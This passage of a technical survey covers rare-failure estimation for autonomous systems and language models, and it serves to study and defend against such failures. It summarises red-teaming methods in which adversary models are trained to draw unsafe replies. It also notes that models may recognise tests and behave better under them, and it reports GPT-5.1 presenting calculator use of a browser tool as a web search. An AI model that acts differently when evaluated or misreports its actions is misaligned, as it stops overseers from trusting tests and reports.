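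*Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (Arief, Cen and colleagues, 2022) measured how loose such bounds are. In its driving test, one car cuts in front of a self-driving car while another follows close behind. One million Monte Carlo runs gave a reference value of about 2 crashes per 100,000 runs. The table compares this value with the estimates from three versions of deep importance sampling. The iterative version collects its training runs in batches around the dominating points found so far.

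| Method | Crashes per 100,000 runs | Runs for a 20% relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 2 | 431,210 |
| Deep importance sampling, no guarantee | 2 | 178,832 |
| Upper bound | 11 | 32,044 |
| Iterative upper bound | 6.7 | 40,231 |

The bounds need fewer runs partly because they estimate larger probabilities. The version without a guarantee simulates its final runs, so an error in the network's output affects only the choice of centres. This version reduced the number of runs by a factor of 2.4, but it also required training a network and searching it.

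The saving was larger, a factor of 43, for a traffic-sign classifier that misread about 2 in a million images under pixel noise. The two upper bounds were about 14 and 10 times the estimate. Arief and colleagues stopped the search after 72 hours, when it had found 100 dominating points and many more remained. The monotonicity condition is also doubtful for images, because a misclassified sign may be classified correctly when the error in every pixel grows.

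### Looking for separate failure regions

Making the search look for different kinds of failure also reduces the risk of a missing centre. In *Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation*, Kinnear and DiazDelaO (2026) borrow the idea of "niches" from evolutionary algorithms, which use them to keep a population spread over several good solutions.

One of their test functions has the same problem as Breitung's example, in which the safety score leads a search away from the more likely failures. The system has two standard normal disturbances and fails if the first reaches 4 or the second reaches 5. The first kind of failure has a probability of 3.17 in 100,000. The score leads the search towards the second kind, which has a probability of only 0.029 in 100,000. In 100 repetitions of a sequential sampling method, the estimates formed two clusters, depending on whether the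 method had found the region with the more likely failures.

Niching importance sampling looks for one failure in each region:

1. It starts from a random run and takes small random steps, repeatedly restricting the search to runs at least as close to failure as the best so far.
2. When it finds a failure or gets stuck, it records the best run and starts again.
3. It rejects any new run that appears to belong to a region it has already visited.
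4. After repeated rejections, it adds increasing amounts of noise to its starting points, and it stops if that does not help.

To check whether two runs belong to the same region, the program simulates the point halfway between them. If that point is further from failure than both runs, the program treats them as belonging to separate regions. In the two-region example, the point halfway between 4.1 and −4.3 is −0.1, which is far from failure, so the program separates them. The point halfway between 4.1 and 5 fails, so the program groups those two together. Each comparison takes one simulation and needs no gradients.

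The program then explores each region with Markov chains, fits a mixture distribution to the failures and uses it as the proposal. On the function above, the initial search found exactly one failure in each of the two regions. On a harder function with four regions, it found all four, some more than once. Kinnear and DiazDelaO report that, on several such functions, the full method consistently found regions that earlier methods missed. The search is still a heuristic. The halfway test can treat two regions as one if a third lies between them, and the search can miss a small region if no starting point leads to it.

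### Failures on every side

A single centre may not be enough even when there is only one failure region. In the earlier example, the system fails everywhere outside a sphere of radius 4. These failures form one connected region, but it surrounds the origin, and every point on the sphere is a dominating point.

With ten disturbances, this system fails in about 10% of runs, so Monte Carlo sampling needs only about 900 runs for a 10% relative error. Sampling from a proposal centred on one of the nearest failures would need about 80 billion runs for the same error. Half of the failures in operation lie on the opposite side of the origin from the proposal's centre, but only about three in 100,000 runs drawn from the proposal land there. A sample of 10,000 runs from the proposal will therefore usually miss at least half of the failure probability, even though most of those runs fail.

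Adding more centres helps only gradually. In 2021, Arief and colleagues tested a five-dimensional version whose failure probability was slightly over 1 in 100 million. Cross-entropy proposals with 25, 50 and 75 normal components all underestimated this probability, although larger mixtures came closer. Their apparent errors were nevertheless small once the sample exceeded 20,000 runs. Deep-PrAE gave valid upper bounds with 49 to 153 dominating points, depending on the size of its network.

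A tester can detect the ten-dimensional case with little computation by running Monte Carlo sampling first, since 1,000 runs would produce about 100 failures in that case and almost certainly none in the five-dimensional case.

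## Can one method both find failures and measure their probability?

One method can do both in principle, because a sampler that drew exactly from the failure distribution would also be the ideal proposal for importance sampling. Practical methods only approximate such a sampler. Some miss whole kinds of failure, and others find varied failures but don't provide the information needed to estimate their probability.

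### What a stress-testing objective leaves out

The Kullback–Leibler divergence between two distributions depends on which one comes first. Let q(x) be the distribution of the runs that a search produces, and let p*(x) be the failure distribution. The reverse divergence averages over the search's own runs:

D(q ‖ p*) = E_q[ log q(x) − log p*(x) ].

If q produces only failures, then p*(x) = p(x)/P_fail for every run, and the divergence becomes

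D(q ‖ p*) = log P_fail − ( E_q[log p(x)] + H(q) ).

Here H(q) = −E_q[log q(x)] is the entropy of q, which measures how spread out its runs are. Since P_fail is fixed, the search gets closest to the failure distribution when it maximises the average log-likelihood of its failures plus H(q).

Adaptive stress testing (AST) maximises only the first of these terms once all its runs fail. Without the entropy term, the best q puts every run on the most likely failure. Many reinforcement-learning algorithms can add an entropy bonus to encourage exploration. If the bonus has weight λ, the best q is proportional to p(x)^(1/λ) over the failing runs, so it matches the failure distribution only when λ = 1. With λ = 0.1 in the one-number example, half of the search's runs would lie within 0.017 of 4, whereas half of the failures in operation lie within 0.16 of 4.

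### A lower bound from failing runs

A divergence is never negative, so the same equation gives a lower bound on the failure probability for any q that produces only failures:

log P_fail ≥ E_q[ log p(x) − log q(x) ].

The gap between the two sides is the reverse divergence.

Suppose a search in the one-number example returns 4 plus an exponential random number with rate 4, whose mean is 0.25. The average of x² is then 18.125, so the average of log p(x) is −0.919 − 18.125/2, or −9.98. The entropy is 1 − log 4, or −0.39. (The entropy of a continuous distribution can be negative.) The two add up to −10.37, which corresponds to a probability of 3.14 in 100,000, compared with the true value of 3.17 in 100,000.

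| Runs that the search produces | Average log p(x) | Entropy | Lower bound, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always exactly 4 | −8.92 | −∞ | 0 |
| Uniform between 4 and 4.01 | −8.94 | −4.61 | 0.13 |
| 4 plus an exponential number | −9.98 | −0.39 | 3.14 |
| The failure distribution | −9.87 | −0.49 | 3.17 |

The first search is the best by the AST objective, and the third is the worst. The narrow uniform search gives a poor bound because it accounts only for failures between 4 and 4.01.

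The bound uses the same weights, p(x)/q(x), as importance sampling, so a tester who has the weights can calculate both the bound and the importance-sampling estimate. The estimate is the ordinary average of the weights, and the bound is their geometric mean, which is never larger. With the exponential search above, the weights vary so little that an estimate from one run has a relative error of about 10%. The normal proposal centred on the most likely failure needs about 450 runs for that precision.

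The bound also holds if the search has missed a failure region. For example, if the system also fails at −4.2 and below, the true probability is 4.50 in 100,000, and 3.14 in 100,000 is still a correct lower bound. But a lower bound can only show that a system fails too often, not that it is safe enough.

When a search also produces passing runs, as most do, the bound is the share of runs that fail multiplied by the geometric mean of the failing runs' weights. For the normal proposal centred at 4, this gives only 0.69 in 100,000. The tester also has to know q(x). Warner and colleagues report the average log-density of their truck collisions under the disturbance model, but a bound would also require the density of each collision under the adversary's network.

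### The forward divergence and the cross-entropy method

The forward divergence averages over the true failures instead:

D(p* ‖ q) = E_p*[ log p*(x) − log q(x) ].

Minimising the forward divergence requires q to give a high density to failures wherever they occur. A sampler that reproduces the region above 4 exactly but never samples below −4.2 misses 30% of the failure probability. Its reverse divergence is only 0.35, but its forward divergence is infinite. A normal proposal centred at 4 has a finite forward divergence because its density is never zero, but adding a second centre at −4.2 lowers the divergence by about 10. SPAIS, the state-dependent method of Delecki and colleagues, minimises the forward divergence.

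The cross-entropy method approximates the average over true failures with weighted failing runs from its current proposal. In the form that Corso and colleagues give, it chooses the parameters θ of the next proposal to maximise

the sum, over the failing runs, of w(x) log q(x; θ).

The penalty for leaving out a region therefore applies only if some training runs reached that region. This is why the cross-entropy method could miss half of the pendulum's failures even though it minimises the forward divergence.

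### The cross-entropy method as a falsifier

Two 2012 papers applied the cross-entropy method to temporal logic for different purposes. *Cross entropy optimisation of importance sampling parameters for statistical model checking* (Jegourel, Legay and Sedwards) used it to estimate how often a random system satisfies a rare property. *Falsification of temporal properties of hybrid systems using the cross-entropy method* (Sankaranarayanan and Fainekos) used it to find violations.

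The falsifier draws inputs from an adjustable distribution, computes the robustness of each run, and shifts the distribution towards inputs that produce low robustness. *Falsification-Based Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which uses a version of this method, describes the target as a distribution of robustness over the permitted starting states and inputs. That target does not depend on the disturbance model.

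Sankaranarayanan and Fainekos considered several families of distributions. One divides the whole input space into cells and learns a probability for each. For the ten-number throttle and brake schedule in the gearbox example, dividing each number's range into four intervals would give about a million cells. Learning a separate distribution for each number takes only 40 probabilities, but it cannot represent a failure that requires a particular combination of throttle and brake. The study also uses graphical models, a compromise that can represent some of the dependencies between numbers. In tests inside the S-TaLiRo toolbox, the cross-entropy falsifier found violations faster and more consistently than the other optimisers.

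In the one-number example, the weighted method settled on a normal proposal with a mean of 4.23. If each round uses an unweighted average, the mean rises to 1.75, 3.51, 4.64, 5.08 and 5.34, and it keeps rising because each new mean is the average of failures sampled from the previous proposal, which were already too far out.

The tester can still estimate the failure probability from this proposal if its density is known. With fresh samples centred at 5.34 and the correct weights, a 10% relative error takes about 1,060 runs instead of 450. Leaving the weights out of the training therefore makes the estimate less precise. If the tester also leaves them out of the final calculation, the result is a find rate of about 91%, not an estimate of the failure probability. A falsifier that has concentrated on one cell has a worse problem, because its proposal may give other failing cells a probability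 of zero.

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) applies the cross-entropy method to rare errors of language models and keeps the importance weights. It limits the size of these weights by mixing the original distribution into the proposal distribution.

### Sampling failures with a diffusion model

Normal distributions and grids of cells are too simple to describe failures that involve hundreds of disturbances. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) replaced them with a diffusion model, the kind of neural network behind many image generators. During training, the program adds random noise to recorded disturbance sequences in small steps, and the network learns to reverse each step. The trained network can then turn pure noise into a new sequence. It also takes a robustness value, so the tester can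 ask for a run at a chosen distance from failure.

The program has no failures to learn from at first, so it works towards them in stages:

1. **Start** with runs drawn from the disturbance model. Set a threshold at the median robustness, and train the network on these runs.
2. **Generate** new disturbances, asking for robustness values between the current threshold and failure.
3. **Simulate** them and measure their actual robustness.
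4. **Lower** the threshold to the median of the new runs, but not past the point of failure.
5. **Retrain** the network on all stored runs below the threshold, and return to the second step until the threshold reaches failure.

The F-16 collision-avoidance test used the lowest 30% as its threshold instead of the median. Giving the program a particular robustness value as an input speeds up learning. On a simple two-dimensional problem, the program needed four rounds with this input and eight without it.

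Delecki and colleagues compared the method with AST and with a cross-entropy method that used a mixture of two normal distributions. All three methods had the same number of simulations, which was 100,000 on the two hardest problems. One was a simulated lunar lander that fails if it touches down outside its landing pad, with 400 disturbances per run. The other was an F-16 with 1,200.

The researchers also collected 1,000 failures by Monte Carlo sampling to see what typical failures look like. For the lander, which fails in about 5.6 of every 10 million runs, this took 2 billion runs and the equivalent of 520 days on one processor core. Coverage in the table is the share of these true failures that had a generated run at least as close as their fifth-nearest true failure.

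| System and method | Runs that fail after training | Coverage of true failures | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lander, diffusion | 67% | 88% | 7.2 |
| Lander, AST | 91% | 3% | 9.2 |
| Lander, cross-entropy | 0% | none | 0.7 |
| F-16, diffusion | 69% | 98% | 7.6 |
| F-16, AST | 41% | 0.2% | 12.9 |
| F-16, cross-entropy | 42% | 34% | 0.7 |

AST had the highest find rate on the lander, but nearly all its failures were of one kind. This collapse is expected because AST's objective has no entropy term. The diffusion model found two ways the lander can drift off the pad, each caused by a roughly constant error in its measured position and angle. The truck tests described earlier showed the same pattern.

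High coverage does not mean the failures appear in the right proportions. In the two-region example, 70% of failures lie above 4 and 30% below −4.2. A sampler that produced equal numbers of each could still have 100% coverage. The study also measures density, which is higher when generated runs fall where true failures are common, but high density does not guarantee the right proportions either. The training loop has no importance weights to correct for how the network selected its own training runs.

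The diffusion method therefore produces a varied set of failures but doesn't estimate the failure probability. All the probabilities in the study come from Monte Carlo sampling. Delecki and colleagues mention that diffusion models can potentially compute likelihoods, which would make weighting possible, but they don't do this. SPAIS does estimate a failure probability, but it needs the simulator's state at every step, while the diffusion method needs only the robustness at the end of a run.

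### Later diffusion methods

The original method assumes a fixed starting situation. Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, gave the network the starting positions and speeds of two cars at a four-way junction. The car under test always arrives from the south, and the other car can come from any direction. Their Monte Carlo tests took three weeks on a computer cluster:

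| Other car comes from | Runs | Failures | Failures per million runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 2.5 million | 1,892 | 757 |
| East | 11 million | 1,017 | 92.5 |
| West | 50 million | 1,083 | 21.7 |
| South | 707.2 million | 1,028 | 1.45 |

*Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) trained a separate network for each of the four directions cars came from. One network may not be enough, because a single network for all four directions learned from unbalanced data and overlooked failures that involved cars from some of them. The network for the south took about 16 hours to train on a single graphics processor.

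Finding varied failures can conflict with reproducing their true frequencies. If the other car were equally likely to come from each direction, about 87% of failures would involve a car from the north, and only one in 600 a car from the south. A sampler that matched these proportions would almost never produce the southern failures. Using a separate network for each direction solves this problem, but combining the networks into an overall failure distribution requires each direction's failure probability, which they do not provide.

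Khandait, Biswas and colleagues (2026) connect diffusion-based falsification to importance sampling more directly in *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)*. Their method starts with p_θ, a diffusion model of inputs and the resulting trajectories, and multiplies its density by exp(βS), where S is a learned score that is higher for runs closer to failure. They prove that, among all distributions with at least the same average score, this tilted distribution diverges least from p_θ. In the one-number example, tilting the standard normal distribution with S = x and β = 4 gives a normal distribution centred at 4, which is the proposal from the previous section.

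The same formula gives the importance weight, Z exp(−βS), where Z is the constant that makes the tilted distribution sum to one. A tester could use these weights to estimate how often p_θ produces failures. But Khandait and colleagues designed the method for falsification and say that p_θ need not represent the system under test faithfully. The estimate would match the failure probability in operation only if the learned model p_θ were accurate. In their tests, the method found failures about as well as the best existing tools, or better.

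### One surrogate for all three tasks

In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023), Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues set out to find failures, identify the most likely one and estimate the failure probability from the same runs. Their program fits a Gaussian process that predicts the chance of failure for every input. The program needs only a pass or fail result from each run, so it also works without a robustness score.

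In every round, the program chooses three new inputs, each for a different purpose:

- **Exploration** tests an input where the prediction is most uncertain. It favours likely inputs at first, and this preference fades so that the search eventually covers the whole range.
- **Boundary refinement** tests an input where the predicted chance of failure is close to 50%.
- **Failure sampling** draws an input from the predicted failure region, in proportion to its density under the disturbance model.

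At the end, the program lists the failures it has observed and picks the one with the highest density p(x). To estimate the failure probability, it lays a grid of 500 × 500 points over the inputs. It adds up p(x) at the points where the surrogate predicts failure, then divides by the total for all the points. This takes 250,000 predictions but no further simulations.

The boundary has to be accurate for this to work. If a surrogate in the one-number example put the boundary at 4.1 instead of 4, the estimate would be 2.07 in 100,000, about 35% too low. The program also has to find every important region. Moss and colleagues tested the three strategies separately on a problem with two square failure regions, using 90 runs each time:

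| Strategy | Share of runs that failed | Relative error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration only | 4% | 4.4% |
| Boundary refinement only | 41% | 94% |
| Failure sampling only | 71% | 22% |
| All three | 30% | 3.6% |

The strategy that found the most failures gave an estimate five times less accurate than the one that found the fewest. Boundary refinement alone tended to concentrate on one region. The combined strategy gave the best estimate and found the most likely failure.

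With 999 runs, the full method had relative errors of 0.7%, 0.7% and 0.1% on three test problems with known answers. Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads its runs evenly over the range, had errors of 45%, 24% and 10% with the same kind of surrogate.

The main application was a neural network, intended for an autonomous cargo aircraft, that detects runways in camera images. A flight simulator generated the images from the approach angle and the distance to the runway. The disturbance model gave the angle a normal distribution with a mean of 3° and a standard deviation of 0.5°, and made shorter distances more likely. A failure was an image in which the network missed the runway.

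The program found failures in 571 of 999 runs (57%), but it estimated the failure probability at 5.8 in 1,000, about a hundred times lower. Monte Carlo sampling would have found about six failures in the same number of runs, giving a relative error of about 41%. The surrogate's estimate settled after just over 400 runs.

A stable estimate can still be wrong, as happened with the pendulum, and this version of the method does not provide a margin of error. The surrogate could miss a small failure region between the tested points, and the estimate would then omit it. The study includes no independent check of the runway figure. About 17,000 Monte Carlo runs would have provided one with a relative error of 10%, and that number of runs seems reasonable for single images.

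For systems that can pass or fail on the same input, Moss and colleagues use a different estimate, which weights the results of the actual runs and does have a confidence interval. 9% of the program's runs failed on a one-dimensional test problem with a failure probability of about 4.1 in 10,000.

Of these three designs, only Bayesian safety validation both finds failures and estimates their probability, and it needs very few runs. Moss and colleagues report that their work was supplementing the aircraft's certification process with the US Federal Aviation Administration. They also emphasise that the estimated probability depends heavily on the disturbance model, which recorded flight data could improve.

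The method is hard to extend to long runs with many disturbances. The time needed to fit a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of runs, and a grid with 500 values for each of ten inputs would have about 10²⁷ points. Moss and colleagues suggest replacing the grid with adaptive importance sampling in higher dimensions, but their experiments had only one or two inputs.

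## How do search and estimation differ in tests of language models?

The disturbance model for the runway detector in the previous section covered only two numbers, but a language model accepts text of any length on any subject. Researchers have no agreed probability distribution for what people will type. Estimating how often a model will misbehave in use requires such a distribution, while red-teaming, the search for inputs that make a model misbehave, does not.

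### How the terms carry over

The system under test is the language model, which generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The disturbance x is the prompt, or the whole conversation so far. The disturbance model p(x) is the distribution of prompts in realistic use. A failure is a harmful or forbidden reply.

A program can check whether two aircraft came too close, but another language model usually has to judge whether a reply is harmful, and it makes mistakes. If the true failure probability is 1 in 100,000 and the judging model wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless replies, the estimate will be about 100 times too high.

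Most models choose their tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a harmless reply on one attempt and a harmful one on the next. A tester could treat those random choices as part of the disturbance, but many studies vary only the prompt or only the reply.

A language model may also recognise a test and behave differently. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real user traffic as looking like an evaluation, compared with almost 100% of some traditional test sets. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, the test will underestimate its failure probability in real use.

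The largest gap is the lack of a prompt distribution, p(x). The ACAS X studies could draw encounters from a statistical model built on radar data. AI companies have records of past conversations, but these are mostly private and come from people using an earlier model. People who want harmful output also adapt their prompts to the model, so p(x) partly depends on the system under test. Each study below therefore uses a substitute for p(x), and its numbers hold only for that substitute.

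### A search that favours likely prompts

Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ASTPrompter*, applied adaptive stress testing (AST) to language models. They trained one language model as an adversary, which adds text to a harmless Reddit conversation before the model under test continues it. The adversary's reward is a weighted sum of three terms:

- how harmful the reply is;
- how harmful the adversary's text and the reply are together;
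- the log-probability of the adversary's text, divided by its length in tokens.

A safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, scores the harm. The log-probability comes from the model under test and measures how likely that model would be to write the adversary's text itself. The likelihood term therefore favours text that is typical of the model, which may differ from what real users type.

Unlike the original AST, which sums the log-likelihoods, this version divides the sum by length. A 40-token prompt and a 10-token prompt with the same average log-probability therefore receive the same likelihood reward, although the longer one is far less probable.

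The table compares ASTPrompter with other sources of prompts in three-turn conversations with Llama-3.1 8B. Log-perplexity is the average negative log-probability per token, so lower values mean more likely prompts.

| Source of the prompts | Replies judged unsafe | Mean log-perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| ASTPrompter | 39.0% | 3.67 |
| Model fine-tuned on a toxicity dataset | 7.4% | 3.53 |
| AdvPrompter, an automated method that ignores likelihood | 5.7% | 4.42 |
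| Hostile prompts written by people | 3.0% | 4.28 |
| Untuned copy of the model | 2.6% | 3.07 |

ASTPrompter found far more failures than the two red-teaming methods that ignore likelihood, and its prompts were also more likely. Hardy and colleagues report that they were 2.1 times as likely as AdvPrompter's, but that factor is per token. For 20-token prompts with these averages, the factor is about 3 million. By the same calculation, an ASTPrompter prompt is about 160,000 times less likely than one from the untuned model, so the failures it finds still come from prompts that are unusual under the model.

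The 39% measures how often the search finds failures. Only the 2.6% in the bottom row resembles a failure probability, because the untuned model's prompts are ordinary samples from the distribution that ASTPrompter uses to score likelihood. Even that figure applies only to conversations in which a language model writes both sides.

The find rate also depends on the adversary. In a separate comparison of four models trained as the adversary, the average harm score of Llama's replies ranged from 0.07 to 0.70. All the models under test were base models, not yet trained to follow instructions or refuse harmful requests, so the results show little about finished chatbots.

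Training the adversary for harm alone, with no weight on likelihood, made its prompts less likely, even though the more likely prompts from any given method tended to succeed more often. Hardy and colleagues also used the failures to repair GPT-2, an old model without safety training. After they trained it to avoid text like the adversary's, it produced about 45% less unsafe output under attack.

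*Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) searches for categories of user queries that make a model break its rules and are general enough to occur in real use. A category is a better starting point for estimation than a single prompt, because a company could count how many of its users' queries belong to it. A single 20-token prompt with ASTPrompter's average likelihood has a probability of about 1 in 10³², so even if the model always failed on it, that prompt would add almost nothing to the failure probability.

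### Rare outputs from small models

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) made up for the missing distribution by defining eight simple ones, such as random hexadecimal characters or English words. Each token in a prompt was independent of the others. A "failure" was the model choosing one particular token as its most likely next token, which is harmless but can be checked exactly by a computer. The longer-term aim, described in the Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, is to replace that token with a "catastrophe detector" that recognises actions leading to large-scale harm.

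Wu and Hilton used three small models with one, two and four layers. They ran each on about 4.3 billion random prompts per distribution to obtain reference probabilities, and selected tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They then limited each estimator to about 65,000 runs, too few for Monte Carlo sampling to produce most of these tokens even once.

"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" tests two kinds of method, importance sampling and activation extrapolation. One version of importance sampling changes the token probabilities at each position in the prompt independently, while the other uses a Markov chain and can account for combinations of tokens.

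Activation extrapolation uses the numbers the model computes internally, called activations, and does not need to find a prompt that produces the target token. The better version splits each recorded activation into two uncorrelated parts and combines the first part from one run with the second part from another. This turns 65,000 runs into about 4.3 billion artificial combinations, and the method counts how many would produce the target token. The simpler version fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score.

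The table converts Wu and Hilton's squared errors, measured on a logarithmic scale, into the typical factor by which an estimate was too high or too low. The constant is the best single guess for all the tokens, and Monte Carlo sampling could do roughly as well here.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Bell-curve extrapolation | 11 | 12 | 12 |
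| Recombined activations | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| Importance sampling, independent positions | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Importance sampling, Markov chain | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

Importance sampling did best, but an error of a factor of five is still large. Wu and Hilton point out that any red-teaming method can become an importance-sampling estimator if its weights can be calculated. They built their Markov-chain version from an existing red-teaming algorithm.

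Extrapolation might still work when search is hopeless. Suppose a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that gives one particular hash is computationally infeasible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random. If that hash counts as a failure, a tester can estimate the probability of failure without finding an input that causes it.

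Parulekar and Liu (2026) reran the benchmark in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* and reached a different ranking. Importance sampling often found no example of the rarest tokens and returned an estimate of exactly zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted every method's output with a fitted formula, which removed the zeros. But fitting that formula requires the true probabilities, which a tester would not have in practice.

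Parulekar and Liu also introduced an estimator that applies splitting, the method of successive thresholds described earlier, to a distribution fitted to the activations. When they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new estimator did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with recombining activations on the two-layer model. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, recombining activations did better because it tends to overestimate.

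The choice of penalty matters a great deal. The main measure that Wu and Hilton used gives a penalty of 6.7 to an estimate ten times too low, but only 1.4 to one ten times too high. The new estimator gives the probability under the fitted distribution, so its estimate is wrong if that distribution fits the tails poorly.

The reference values are uncertain as well. A token with a probability of 1 in a billion appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, which gives a relative error of nearly 50%. The 2026 study therefore replaces the ranking from 2024, but used the same three small models and the same single-token failures.

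### Many replies to one prompt

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) extends estimation from single tokens to complete harmful replies. It holds the prompt fixed and estimates how often the model's random sampling produces a harmful answer.

One study tested models on 313 harmful requests from a standard benchmark. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next token, it gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. When it generated 10,000 random replies to each request, 74% of the requests received at least one harmful reply. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. The higher percentages are find rates, which grow with the number of attempts.

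Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate the probability of a harmful reply to each request. They sampled replies from a modified version of the model that produces harmful replies more often. The estimates matched Monte Carlo results with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They could estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies, whereas 500 replies from the original model would have only about a 5% chance of containing a failure.

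The researchers checked their estimates against Monte Carlo sampling with 10,000 replies per request, and they left out requests for which those replies contained no failure. These checks cannot confirm the estimates that are far below 1 in 10,000. The estimation method also needs access to the model's weights.

Small changes in wording greatly changed the estimated probability of a harmful reply. The researchers had another model reword each request in 25 harmless ways, much as different users might phrase the same question. For one request to Phi-4, the estimate rose from about 1 in a million to 19%. Testers therefore can't infer much about deployment from an accurate estimate for one prompt unless they also know how users phrase the request.

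In 2025, the non-profit research lab Transluce published a related method, the propensity bound. Its summary in 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* describes the bound as a lower limit on how often and how strongly a model's replies meet a criterion written in ordinary language. Transluce trains agents to write realistic prompts that bring out a chosen behaviour in open-weight models, including versions of Llama and Qwen.

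Rare behaviours give such an agent almost no reward to learn from. The talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* explains that sampling replies from a separate proposal model gives a smoother reward. The bound uses the same principle as the lower bound from failing runs in the previous section. A high value shows that the model readily produces the behaviour in response to the agent's prompts, but not how often users write such prompts. A low value does not show that the behaviour is rare.

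### Forecasting from a small sample

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start with the probability that a given query produces the unwanted behaviour, which they call its elicitation probability. Even if each of 100,000 queries has an elicitation probability of only 1 in 100,000, there is a 63% chance that at least one will produce the behaviour.

The forecasts estimate p, the highest elicitation probability a tester should expect among n queries. Extreme-value theory, which describes the statistics of very large or very small observations, suggests that −log p falls by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose the highest value is about 1 in a million among 100 queries and 1 in 10,000 among 1,000 queries. On a base-10 scale, −log p has fallen from 6 to 4, a factor of two-thirds. Applying that factor twice more gives 2.67 and then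 1.78, so the forecast is about 0.2% for 10,000 queries and 1.7% for 100,000. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten highest values in the test sample.

Tests of the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest value among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the transformed probabilities.

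Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because estimating the probability of any harmful answer would have taken many more samples. Angell and colleagues' importance sampling makes the broader estimate practical, at least for models whose weights are available.

The forecasts assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. A language model wrote the queries in the experiments, so the assumption held by design. In real use, people can change their queries in response to the model's answers. Jones and colleagues warn that the alternative, optimising prompts to find failures, can find failures too rare to ever occur in practice and can miss failures that matter.

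### Studies that report both a failure and a rate

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, September 2026) introduced RareTrap, which collects failing prompts and estimates their total probability in the same run. The failures were replies that ran to at least 20,000 tokens or repeated themselves almost endlessly. Both kinds waste computing power, and a program can detect them without a judge.

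RareTrap draws 200 standard normal numbers and converts them into a 40-token prompt, using the internal token representations of a second, surrogate language model. Because the starting numbers have a known distribution, subset simulation works much as it does for a building or a vehicle. RareTrap measures how close a prompt is to failure by the length or repetitiveness of the reply.

With the same surrogate for all ten open-weight models, the probability of an over-long reply ranged from 0.13% to 100%. The next table shows how the estimates for four of the models changed with the surrogate.

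| Model under test | Model is its own surrogate | Qwen3-0.6B is the surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 54.5% | 0.93% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 30.5% | 1.8% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 1.9% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.33% | 0.39% |

Nemotron looks far worse than Mistral in the first column and better in the second, but the first column is not a fair comparison because each model received prompts from a different distribution. Eshra and colleagues also tested two newer models with two shared surrogates. Switching surrogates changed one estimate by a factor of 56, but the order of the two models stayed the same for both kinds of failure. A shared surrogate may therefore be good enough for comparing models even when the absolute figures mean little. Eshra and colleagues say the figures are not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

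RareTrap also worked on commercial models without access to their weights. It estimated the probability of an over-long reply at 0.0335% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, using 3,700 runs, and at 1.3% for GPT-5.4 at its highest effort. The same number of Monte Carlo runs on Claude would have produced about one failure. These two estimates are less reliable than the others because RareTrap assumes that a prompt always gets the same reply, while the commercial models chose tokens at random. RareTrap generally agreed with Monte Carlo sampling in direct comparisons, but these covered only four configurations.

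OpenAI had already tried using its users' past conversations, the most direct substitute for p(x). *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) argues that most evaluations before release provide limited evidence about how often unwanted behaviour will occur. The method takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last reply, and has the new model write another. The share of bad replies is a Monte Carlo estimate of the new model's failure probability.

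*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* used about 1.3 million conversations from several GPT-5 models. Before GPT-5.4's release, the researchers registered predictions for 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour, then compared them with real use. Across all the models, the median estimate was off by a factor of 1.5, and the worst errors were around a factor of ten. According to the paper's forum version, the GPT-5.4 predictions got the direction of change right 92% of the time for behaviours whose frequency changed by at least a factor of 1.5.

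The same replies also showed that GPT-5.1 sometimes used a browser tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a web search. This was the only new kind of misalignment OpenAI identified in the ChatGPT traffic it studied. In a retrospective test, OpenAI found that the simulation would have exposed it before release.

Much of the error came from imperfect simulation, such as web searches that no longer return the same results, and some came from changes in what users asked. Outside testers can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations, but estimates based on it were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates based on OpenAI's recent data.

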